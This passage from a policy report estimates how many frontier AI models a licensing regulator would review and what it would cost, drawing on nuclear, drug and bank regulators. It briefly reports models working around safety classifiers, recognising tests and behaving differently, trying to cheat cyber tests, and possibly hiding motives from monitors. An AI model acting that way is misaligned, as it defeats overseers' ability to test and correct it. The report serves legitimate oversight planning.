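Developers' own documents support much of this sorting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks at the time. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page separates new system cards from addenda and lists GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI's total is certainly too low, since nearly all the releases in it came out in the autumn.

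If all nine uncertain releases need full reviews, the three companies would need 15 a year instead of six. Claude Opus 5 shows why these releases are hard to classify. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model matched or beat Fable 5 on many evaluations but was weaker in the most concerning abilities, such as cyberattack, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on them. A reviewer could reasonably treat it as a new frontier model or as a safer relative of one already approved.

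One model can need more than one licensing decision. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with some of those safeguards removed. One review could cover the model's capabilities, but the two versions would need separate arguments about safeguards and users.

### Automatic approval and internal use

ControlAI proposes automatic approval as part of its licence for applications built on a model. The same rule could apply to new versions of the model itself if they were "substantially similar" to an approved one and not significantly more capable. Developers already do something like this. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the frontier safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable.

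Applying the rule to the 17 clear amendments could remove more than half of the three companies' filings. Someone would still have to identify which earlier model each new one resembles and check that the two are similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model built on Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes one built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each step in such a chain might pass as a small change even if the last model differs a good deal from the first. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed.

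The earlier approval must also have been for a similar use. Anthropic skipped some manual tests of Opus 4.8 because Mythos was more capable. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, found this understandable but did not love it, and worried that the comparison was with a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. A licence to offer Mythos Preview to selected partners would be weak evidence that the public could safely use a somewhat weaker model. For these reasons, "automatic" approval would probably mean a short amendment review in most cases.

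The number of models covered also depends on whether the law applies to internal use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers. A licence required only for release to customers would not cover this use. If the law treated internal use as deployment, the regulator would review a model like Mythos 5 earlier, and the extra cases would be models that never leave the company. Neither forecast includes those models.

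### Open-weight and foreign models

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. Seven are American, three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the others are Mistral of France and Aramco of Saudi Arabia. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A licensing law would probably do the same, so it would not cover Chinese models sold only in China.

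Some of the listed models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The EU exempts open-source models from some of its basic duties unless they pose systemic risk, according to RiskTemplate's *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations* (2026). A licensing regulator has good reason to be at least as strict, because once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. The safety case therefore has to hold without any safeguards. Each substantially new open-weight model should get a full review, even if a similar model behind a company's own service would need only an amendment.

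Other companies will then adapt the model, and if the law treated each adaptation as a new model, they could all have to apply for a licence. Epoch AI notes that EU discussions have leaned towards covering an adaptation only if it "significantly modifies" the risk, and the counts below use the same rule. A foreign developer might also publish its weights without applying. The regulator would then have to act against the companies that host or sell the model, which is legal work and belongs under fixed functions.

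### Three caseloads

| Case | Developers | Full reviews a year | Amendment reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Middle | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| High | 20 | 60 | 130 |

In the low case, the law covers only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year. These are the five that Epoch AI tracks as leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. No foreign developer qualifies, and an open-weight model counts only if one of the five publishes it. The three companies in the release count submit the six releases that clearly need a full review, and Meta and SpaceXAI submit one each. The nine uncertain releases are treated as amendments, and Meta and SpaceXAI add three more. Smaller models get automatic approval.

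The middle case uses a threshold of 10^26 and includes foreign and open-weight developers that offer their models in the country. It assumes ten developers, made up of the five leaders and five others, perhaps three of them foreign. If about half of the uncertain releases need full reviews, the three companies would file about ten applications, and the other seven developers might file ten between them. The total of 20 lies between Kumar and Manning's 17 new models for 2026 and 23 for 2027. The three companies would also file about 26 amendments, allowing for the OpenAI releases missing from the count, and the other developers would file two each.

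The high case sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, counts internal use and has no automatic approval. Epoch AI had found 12 developers above that level by mid-2025, and cheaper computing will bring in more, including smaller open-weight and foreign developers, so this case assumes 20. Kumar and Manning's median implies 40 new models in 2027. Adding one internal model per developer brings the total to 60 full reviews. There would also be 130 amendments a year, if each of the three companies files fifteen and each of the other 17 developers files five. Both amendment rates are guesses, though OpenAI's four addenda and updates in one autumn suggest that fifteen a year is possible.

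All three cases assume a single licence for each model and no repeat applications after a refusal.

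## How many hours does it take to review a safety case?

A full review of a new frontier model would probably take about 2,500 reviewer-hours, though anywhere from 1,000 to 6,000 is plausible. Reviewing an amendment would take about 250. No government or developer has published how many hours it took to review a full safety case for a frontier model, so these figures come from adding up smaller pieces of work. The most useful of these is a review of a single Google DeepMind argument, which took six outside researchers about 620 hours.

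### The work in one review

In the earlier example, a developer claims that its filtered model gives novices no meaningful help towards a biological weapon, citing a laboratory trial and tests of the filters. Reviewers would have six tasks.

| Task | Example | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Check the argument's structure | Would the conclusion follow if both claims were true? Does it cover people with some training as well as novices? | Safety engineering |
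| Check the evidence | Did the trial have enough participants to detect an effect? | Biology, statistics |
| Rerun or extend tests | Repeat some of the developer's tests, then give the model better tools or more time | Machine-learning engineering |
| Try to defeat the safeguards | Search for prompts that get past the filters | Red-teaming (simulated attack), with a biologist to judge the answers |
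| Question the developer | Ask how it trained the filters, and interview staff separately | Experience of training frontier models |
| Write the decision | Give reasons and set licence conditions | Law, with the lead reviewer |

A general-purpose model needs an argument like this for each serious danger. It is reasonable to assume four: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by the model, and AI research that the model speeds up dangerously.

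Specialists in one danger can't easily replace specialists in another. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates frontier models, faced this problem in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had assumed that if its model could not automate AI research, it could not automate research in other dangerous fields either. The reviewers thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply because they lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

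Questioning the developer can change the evidence. During METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because a model under such pressure could learn to leave its real motives out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them.

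### The nearest evidence

Only one review of a frontier AI safety case appears to have a published figure for effort. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or 624 hours in total at eight hours a day over 13 weeks. The paper also describes the effort as about 1.5 full-time people, which would be 780 hours.

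The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then worked together to check its logic, map the ways the model could cause harm, weigh the test results and write three counter-arguments. Their hours include some training, since a few of them had never worked on a safety case. The hours do not include rerunning tests or more than one round of comments, and the developer was only slightly involved.

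METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports involved much more contact with the developer. METR gives the dates of the reviews but not the hours they took, and says only that its team was small. An asterisk in the table marks an assumption.

| Work | What it covered | Sum | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues | One argument, without new tests | 6 people × 13 weeks × 8* hours | 624 |
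| METR, August to October 2025 | Sabotage report for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 4* people × 10 weeks × 20* hours | 800 |
| METR, February to March 2026 | Sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | 4* people × 3 weeks × 20* hours | 240 |
| METR, March to April 2026 | One section of a risk report | 4* people × 7.5 weeks × 20* hours | 600 |
| METR, published March 2026 | Attacks on some of Anthropic's internal monitoring | 1 person × 3 weeks × 40* hours | 120 |

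The estimate depends heavily on the assumed team size and working time. The 2025 review would have taken 200 hours if two people had spent a quarter of their time on it, and 2,400 hours if six people had worked on it full time.

Audit prices offer a rough check on estimates of review time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and largely trust what the company tells them. The paper counts METR's 2025 review among the first audits of this kind and estimates their cost at $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, auditors verify most or all of a safety case, reproduce a sample of the company's tests and interview staff, for about $1 million or more.

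The Institute for Progress rate of about $350,000 per employee works out to $233 an hour over 1,500 productive hours. At that rate, the price of the cheaper audit would cover about 1,300 to 2,600 hours, and the price of the more expensive one at least 4,300. The true hours are probably lower, because the prices also have to cover computing and subcontractors, and private auditors may charge more per hour. According to the paper, its prices are loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". Still, the more expensive audit is closer to a licensing review, which suggests that a few hundred hours would be too few.

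### Testing a model and judging an argument

UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If testing began on the day of the announcement and ten people worked eight hours a day for all six days, they would have spent 480 hours. The team size and start date are guesses.

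UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covered only cyberattacks, so it does not show that a regulator could review a model in a week. In one test, Mythos had to take over a simulated corporate network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

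A licensing reviewer would also have to judge how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one and whether the developer's safeguards would stop an attacker from using the model. Some of the answers depend on information that UK AISI doesn't get. The Star reports that AISI's researchers are not told how developers create and train their leading models.

Red-teaming can also take longer than a quick successful attack suggests. UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, which is only 24 reviewer-hours if four people took part. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard has a flaw, but a failed attack is little evidence that the safeguard works unless the attackers were skilled and persistent. Once the developer fixes the flaw, the reviewers also have to attack the new version.

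### Why some reviews take longer

An unfamiliar argument takes longer to review because reviewers have to test its premises as well as its evidence. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would have to match the best humans at stealth to cause severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also had to write their own definition of "severe harm" because the developer had not supplied one. A regulator could define the term once in a published standard, so later reviewers wouldn't have to write their own definitions.

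Disputed evidence can slow the review of even a short argument. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was a chance below 50 per cent. Five people initially answered otherwise, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR took more than seven weeks to review this section of the report, compared with three weeks for the whole sabotage report on the same model.

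Test results are harder to review when a model can tell it is being tested. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the main disagreement was over tests in which Opus 4.6 had behaved well. If the model could tell that the scenarios were artificial, its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Reviewers would need further experiments to measure how often the model recognises a test and whether this changes its behaviour. They also need to read transcripts of successful runs, because a high score may not show the skill the test was meant to measure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of cyber tests tried to get around the rules.

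METR said it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A licensing regulator that decides before release would lack that evidence, so it would have to do more testing or accept more doubt.

Templates should save time. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater (a reason to doubt part of a safety case). The form includes how serious the doubt is and why the developer dismissed it, so a reviewer can go straight to the reasoning. Reusing doubts from earlier cases also helps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) begins its list with doubts inherited from an earlier case, but it leaves several doubts open, including the lack of any derivation for its target of 1 in 10,000.

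A numerical pass mark would save less time than it might seem, because reviewers would still have to agree on the probabilities used in the calculation. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument about cyber misuse and found it difficult, although the attempt could improve the argument.

The easiest way to save review time may be to reject incomplete applications early. The six reviewers of the Google DeepMind case saw on first reading that it was incomplete, and spent much of their time supplying what was missing. They say that with closer contact, they could have sent it back and asked for the missing analysis. AI tools might cut the reading time further.

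### The computing bill

Reviewers also have to pay to run the model, and cheap runs can understate its abilities. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model can read and write in each attempt. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effect of raising this cap on cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The length of the tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about two hours to 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A regulator that tested only at the lower cap could wrongly conclude that a model was unable to complete a day-long hacking task, and approve it.

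A low token cap understates performance most on the longest tasks. UK AISI found that an hour-long task takes an AI agent millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. Newer models also gain more from a higher cap, so a test that was adequate last year may understate what this year's model can do. The effect was strong in cyber, software and mathematics, where a model can check its own work, but on a healthcare benchmark every model levelled off within its usual token budget.

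The price per token depends on what the model does with it. *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark study, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $25 per million tokens written, $5 per million read for the first time and $0.50 per million reread from a cache. An agent on a long task constantly rereads its earlier work. If 90 per cent of its tokens are reread from the cache, 5 per cent are read for the first time and 5 per cent are written, the average price is $1.95 per million.

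The costs below use that price and assume every attempt reaches its cap. The number of short tasks (78) matches the number in one of UK AISI's analyses, and the number of week-long tasks (20) is an assumption.

| Tests | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 78 short cyber tasks, 5 attempts each, capped at 2.5 million | 1 billion | $1,900 |
| The same tasks, capped at 50 million | 19.5 billion | $38,000 |
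| 2 simulated networks, 10 attempts each, capped at 100 million | 2 billion | $3,900 |
| 20 week-long tasks, 5 attempts each, capped at 1 billion | 100 billion | $195,000 |

Without the low-cap run, a full review would cost about $240,000, most of it for the week-long tasks. Newer models may cost more. *EarthVerse* (2026), an Earth-science benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens, twice the output price of Opus 4.6. If the other prices doubled too, a review would cost about $470,000. Twenty full reviews a year would cost $4.7 million to $9.5 million, depending on the model's prices, while the Institute for Progress allows less than $6 million for all of its equipped centre's computing. The share of tokens the model rereads rather than writes affects the cost even more than its list price does. If Opus 4.6 wrote every token afresh, one review would cost $3 million.

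Testers could save money by raising the cap in steps and stopping when the results level off. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. In March it described another method, calculating the cap at which each success costs least. That method would suit a study with a fixed budget, but a licensing regulator also needs to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve by spending more. The law could instead require developers to provide free access, which would remove most of the bill from the regulator's budget. Free access would not reduce the reviewers' work, because longer runs leave them more to read.

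### From tasks to a range

The estimate for a full review assumes four arguments, one for each danger.

| Task | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check structure and evidence | 600 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| Rerun or extend tests | 120 | 480 | 1,920 |
| Try to defeat safeguards | 120 | 360 | 720 |
| Question the developer | 60 | 240 | 480 |
| Write the decision | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Total hours | 1,000 | 2,480 | 6,020 |

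In the middle case, each argument takes 300 hours to check, about half as long as the Google DeepMind case took, because the reviewers are experienced and the developer must submit a complete file. The reviewers run one set of tests, on the scale assumed for Mythos, in the area where the evidence is weakest. Three testers spend three weeks each attacking the biological filters, the cyber filters and the developer's internal monitoring. The reviewers ask 30 questions about each argument, spending two hours on each question, and five people spend a week on the decision. The number of questions is based on METR's two dozen or more on Opus 4.6, but the time per question and the week for the decision are guesses.

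The low case is for a familiar kind of model whose developer uses a standard template and reuses accepted arguments. The high case includes four unfamiliar arguments, each as slow to check as Google DeepMind's, a large set of new tests for every danger, and time to defend a contested decision. If each reviewer has 30 productive hours a week, meeting a 90-day limit would take six or seven people in the middle case and about 15 in the high case.

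The closest evidence for an amendment is METR's second review of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR returned an updated review the next day. If four people worked on it for a full day, the review would have taken 32 hours. Other amendments could take longer, because here the model had not changed and METR already knew the arguments, so about 40 hours is a fair minimum for an amendment that needs no new tests.

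Most amendments to a safety case would need some new testing. Mythos Preview failed UK AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but a newer version of Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. A regulator that relied on the earlier result would have missed the change. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends controlling for compute when comparing generations of models, so testers may also have to rerun the old version under the new compute cap.

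A typical amendment might need two reviewers, two testers and one red-teamer for a week each, with the reviewers checking the changed parts of the argument. Questions and the decision would add another 50 hours, for a total of 250. If the change undermines the whole argument about one danger, checking a replacement could take about 600 hours, as it did for Google DeepMind's case.

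## What do nuclear and drug regulators suggest?

The American government spends roughly $3 million to $7 million reviewing a new reactor or a new drug. At the nuclear regulator's hourly rate, the estimated 2,500 hours to review a frontier AI model would cost less than $1 million. In one respect, reactor and drug regulators are a better guide than testing institutes. They must decide on every application before anyone may use the product, so their workload grows with the number and difficulty of applications. But their ratios give widely different budgets for a year with 30 full AI reviews, from $9 million to about $600 million.

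### Who works at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, fuel plants and other users of radioactive material. Congress gave it $971.5 million and 2,802 full-time equivalents for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the agency asked for $892.3 million and 2,606. NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists staff by task within each programme, and adding up the programmes gives this division:

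| Work | FTE | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 607 | 23% |
| Inspection and other oversight | 561 | 22% |
| Research | 141 | 5% |
| Writing rules | 63 | 2% |
| Emergency response, training, international and other work | 225 | 9% |
| Supervisors and support staff within programmes | 404 | 16% |
| Corporate support and the inspector general | 605 | 23% |
| Total | 2,606 | 100% |

Fewer than a quarter of the staff work on licensing. For each of them, the agency employs 3.3 other people.

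The table also gives a value for u, the support share in the sizing formula. If only corporate support and the inspector general count as support, u is 30 per cent, a little above the 25 per cent in the earlier example. Adding supervisors and support staff within programmes raises it to 63 per cent. An estimate for an AI regulator therefore has to specify whether managers count as support.

Inspecting the country's 95 operating power reactors takes 280 people, or nearly three per reactor. These staff are the nuclear equivalent of standing supervision, and their number depends on how many reactors are running, regardless of applications to build new ones.

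### How long the NRC spends on an application

The NRC charges most applicants by the hour. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) raises the rate from $318 to $337. To calculate it, the agency adds up the pay of staff who work directly on regulation ($361 million), support within programmes ($115 million) and agency-wide support ($312 million), then divides the total by the hours the direct staff work. Support therefore accounts for more than half of the rate. The agency expects each direct employee to work 1,481 productive hours a year, close to the 1,500 used for P in the sizing formula.

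Multiplying the staff requested for each type of application by 1,481 gives the hours budgeted for each one in fiscal 2027.

| Application | Number | Staff for all of them (FTE) | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a small reactor design | 1 | 15 | 22,200 |
| Combined licence to build and run a reactor | 1 | 14 | 20,700 |
| Construction permit for an advanced reactor | 7 | 49 | 10,400 |
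| Renewal of a reactor's licence | 11 | 43 | 5,800 |
| Topical report | 22 | 13 | 900 |
| Amendment or exemption for a running reactor | 522 | 102 | 290 |
| Licensing action for a user of radioactive material | 1,380 | 38 | 40 |

These figures are the hours planned for one year, not the total recorded for a finished review. The larger reviews last longer than a year, and several of the construction permit reviews start partway through the year. At the same staffing, an 18-month permit review would take about 15,500 hours. The figure for amendments is probably too high, because the same 102 people also handle other work, including requests to raise a reactor's power output.

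The NRC's smaller reviews may be a better guide to AI licensing than its reactor reviews. A topical report sets out one method or design feature, such as a way of calculating how a new fuel behaves, that a company can then rely on in later applications. It is therefore roughly comparable to a single argument in a safety case. The NRC budgets about 900 hours to review one, compared with the 620 hours that six reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's argument about scheming. It budgets 290 hours for a reactor amendment, close to the 250 estimated for an AI amendment.

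The NRC also works with companies before they apply. It planned 18 staff for 13 companies at this stage, or about 2,050 hours per company, which is nearly as much as the estimate for a full AI review. The sizing formula has no separate term for this work. An AI regulator would need to do some of it too, because a developer that learns early which evidence reviewers want is less likely to submit an incomplete safety case.

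Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is closer in form to the AI proposals, because it reviews documents called safety cases. The operator has to make the case for safety, and ONR's inspectors examine a sample of it in depth, choosing the parts that matter most. An AI regulator that examined two of a model's four arguments in depth and skimmed the others could save up to 600 of the 2,500 hours, but it could miss a flaw in an argument it skimmed.

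### What a new drug costs to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent $290.4 million reviewing 76 applications in fiscal 2024, an average of $3.8 million each, according to its *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Half of the applications were for drugs with a new active ingredient and half were for biological products. At the NRC's hourly rate, $3.8 million would buy about 11,300 hours, or the work of 7.7 people for a year, which is close to the figure for a reactor construction permit.

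The $290.4 million excludes the FDA's review of investigational drugs, which companies test on people before applying to sell them. The FDA, too, does a good deal of its work before a company applies.

Speed costs extra. Of the 76 applications, 42 received a priority review, which aims for a decision in six months instead of ten. The FDA has never tracked what these reviews cost, so it assumes that the effort rises in proportion to the time saved, by a factor of 10/6, or 1.67. If α is the cost of a standard review, then:

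(42 × 1.67α) + 34α = $290.4 million

This makes a standard review cost $2.8 million and a priority review $4.7 million. The factor is an assumption, though the FDA cites research that supports a range of 1.48 to 2.35. The same rule would put the cost of a review with a 90-day deadline at $9.3 million. The research doesn't support extending the rule that far, but a shorter deadline could plausibly raise the cost, because reviewers in a hurry have to work in parallel and some will start on questions that a colleague's findings later make irrelevant.

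The fee for a new-drug application is a poor guide to the cost of reviewing it. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in fiscal 2027. FDA must set its rates so that application fees raise 20 per cent of the revenue and yearly programme fees raise 80 per cent. The application fee therefore depends on how much money the whole drug programme needs and how many companies FDA expects to apply.

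That programme covers much more than the review of new drugs. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives the programme's base fee revenue for fiscal 2027 as $1.515 billion, before inflation and other adjustments. That is $19.9 million for each of 76 applications, about five times the average cost of a review. The difference pays for work such as overseeing trials, assessing changes to approved drugs and monitoring their safety.

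Even the narrower ratio varies from year to year. In fiscal 2023 the FDA's review costs rose while the number of new drugs it assessed fell, according to Citeline's *US FDA's New Voucher Fee Reveals Standard, Priority Review Cost Spike*. The extra fee for a priority review then rose by 89 per cent. A regulator can't dismiss its toxicologists when applications drop and rehire them the next year, so a quiet year raises the average cost per review. With 20 or 30 applications a year instead of 76, an AI regulator's ratio would probably vary even more.

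### Thirty AI reviews at nuclear and drug rates

Thirty full reviews a year is between the middle and high caseloads estimated earlier. The costs below use a rate of $337 an hour for NRC work, which covers support staff but not inspection or research. The last two rows add the regulators' other work.

| Ratio | Cost of one review | People for 30 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC topical report | $0.3M | 18 | $9M |
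| The 2,500-hour estimate for an AI model | $0.8M | 51 | $25M |
| NRC licence renewal | $2.0M | 117 | $59M |
| NRC construction permit | $3.5M | 210 | $105M |
| FDA new drug | $3.8M | 230 | $115M |
| NRC design certification | $7.5M | 450 | $225M |
| NRC construction permit, with the rest of the agency in proportion | $10.3M | 900 | $309M |
| FDA new drug, with the whole fee-funded programme | $19.9M | 1,200 | $598M |

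The highest estimate is more than 60 times the lowest. Much of this gap arises because the ratios cover different work. A topical report covers only one argument, so four of them, or about $1.2 million, would be a fairer match for a full AI review. At the other end, the last two rows assume, without good reason, that an AI regulator would need as many inspectors, researchers and administrators per application as the NRC or the FDA. The NRC's inspectors oversee 95 reactors that applied for their licences long ago, while an AI regulator would start with perhaps ten companies.

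Excluding the topical report and the two rows for whole agencies, the nuclear and drug ratios give figures from $59 million to $225 million, all well above the $25 million implied by 2,500 hours per review. Either AI models are much easier to review than reactors and drugs, or the 2,500-hour estimate is too low. The estimate's high case, about 6,000 hours, is almost the same as the NRC's figure for renewing a licence, where reviewers already know the plant and the methods. Planning for 6,000 hours therefore looks more sensible than planning for 1,000.

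### Where the comparison breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether drug approval could serve as a model for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that the system works for drugs because several conditions hold:

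- The regulator can tell what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule.
- It knows who the developers are, and can see when they develop and test a product.
- It has established ways to measure the likely harms.
- Other institutions, including doctors, hospitals and insurers, help to keep unapproved products off the market.

Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. The best match is on developers, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model and data-centre operators could notice the computing it takes. The worst is on measurement. Drug reviewers know that a new medicine may damage the liver, how to test for the damage and what it would mean for a patient, and they have large trials from which to estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell, writing in 2024, found no comparable set of indicators for catastrophic harm from AI, and considered this perhaps the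 most important obstacle. Evaluators have since learned a great deal about measuring skills such as hacking, but they are still far from being able to estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster.

When measurement is weak, each review takes more hours because reviewers have to argue about whether a test is the right one before they can interpret its result. Weak measurement also increases the resources needed for fixed functions such as research. The FDA could draw on decades of pharmacology, statistics and cancer research that other institutions had paid for. An AI regulator would have to do or fund more of the research itself, so the NRC's 5 per cent share for research is probably too low.

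The pace of AI development also adds to the work. A reactor design may stay in use for decades, so the NRC can spend years reviewing it and apply what it learns to every reactor of that type. Companies can change an AI model's risks after approval by retraining it or attaching new tools, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes experience harder to reuse. Drug regulators can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but AI regulators may learn little about the next version of a model from an incident with the current one.

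Drug regulation also shows how much work can remain after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. If an AI regulator grants licences on condition that developers do more testing later, it needs staff to make sure they do. Five years would be too late, since the model would probably be obsolete by then.

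Other differences lower the estimate. A reactor application needs an environmental review, which the NRC includes in its published review costs, and an AI licence probably would not. An AI regulator also would not inspect construction or drug manufacturing. It would repeatedly review models from the same few developers, often with arguments and safeguards it had already examined. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company with more products on the way has a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust, because its future profits depend on approvals. The same should be true of AI developers, which release new models even more often. Reviewers who have reason to trust a company's files can spend less time checking them.

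The estimate could be much higher or lower depending on who does the testing. Carpenter and Ezell say the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments a company must run beforehand, which cost far more than the regulator's own decision. Drug companies pay for those experiments, so the FDA's $3.8 million excludes them. AI testing institutes, however, run many tests themselves. The drug ratio would be too low for an AI regulator that did the same, and a fairer guide for one that only checked developers' tests.

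### Do more reviewers bring delay without safety?

Critics of the NRC think that a large review staff slows construction and raises its cost without making reactors correspondingly safer. Hourly billing strengthens their complaint, because the agency collects more when a review takes longer. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and enforce them by capping its fees. The caps apply to applications the NRC accepts from 1 October 2026, and if its staff have set a lower cap for a particular application, they must use that one. The agency expects the caps to "drive increased efficiency and accountability".

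Some evidence supports the critics. The NRC reports that its reviews of licence renewals took far fewer staff hours and much less spending on contractors after it reformed them. If the agency can now reach the same decisions with less work, some of the earlier hours probably added little to safety. It is hard to be sure, though, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that the effects of weaker reviews might not appear for decades.

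The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told lawmakers that the question was whether America could build reactors "at scale, on schedule and at lower cost", FedScoop reported. The proposed budget would cut 196 positions. The agency had already lost 335 employees in fiscal 2025, when only 105 joined, and it projected that another 346 would leave in fiscal 2026.

Cutting staff does not reduce the hours a review needs, and it can make delays worse. If 30 AI reviews needed 2,500 hours each, they would take 51 people a year. A regulator with 40 reviewers would finish about 24 and start the next year with six in the queue. Staff cuts can also make each hour more expensive. The NRC's hourly rate rose by 6 per cent in 2026, mainly because agency-wide support cost almost as much as before but was spread over fewer direct staff. The agency expects to need more technical staff over the next five years.

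Even supporters of new reactors disagree about capping the NRC's fees. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, objected to the caps, arguing that under a 1952 law, fees depend on the hourly rate and the hours worked, and that the NRC has only limited authority to reduce them.

Carpenter and Ezell's argument suggests a reply to the critics, though they do not try to settle whether drug approval is worth its cost. If most of the cost comes from the required experiments, dismissing reviewers saves industry little. The prospect of a demanding review also leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, a benefit not reflected in the number of applications refused. Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries once had looser drug approval than the United States and moved towards the American standard, even though lighter rules might have attracted business.

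The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the way the FDA is funded gives companies leverage over their regulator. By one estimate from 2022, user fees pay for 65 per cent of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates with industry every five years over how it will use the money, and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. The NRC relies on fees even more, for about 85 per cent of its 2027 budget request, but it collects them from many sources, including the owners of 95 power reactors and some 2,200 users of radioactive material. An AI regulator might collect nearly all of its fees from ten companies, and losing even one of them could leave it short of money.

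## What do financial supervisors suggest?

One American regulator has assigned 20 to 65 examiners to each large bank. At those ratios, supervising ten AI developers would take 200 to 650 people, whereas reviewing the middle caseload of applications would take about 40. A licensing regulator would probably need fewer supervisors than those ratios imply, perhaps eight per developer, because its reviewers would already do some of the work that bank examiners do.

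Bank supervisors watch each bank all year rather than approving each loan or account before the bank offers it, so their workload grows with the number, size and complexity of the banks. In the sizing formula this is standing supervision, D × s, and the value to find is s, the number of supervisors per company.

### How examiners supervise a large bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) and *Bank Supervision* (2024), both by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describe how it works. Each large bank has its own team under an examiner-in-charge, who must move to a different bank every five years to avoid growing too close to one company. The team works in the bank's offices or the OCC's, and small groups within it each follow one kind of risk, such as trading.

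1. The examiner-in-charge plans the year's work, and senior managers approve the plan.
2. The law requires a full examination at least every 12 months. At a large bank, the team splits this into several targeted examinations, each on one product, function or risk.
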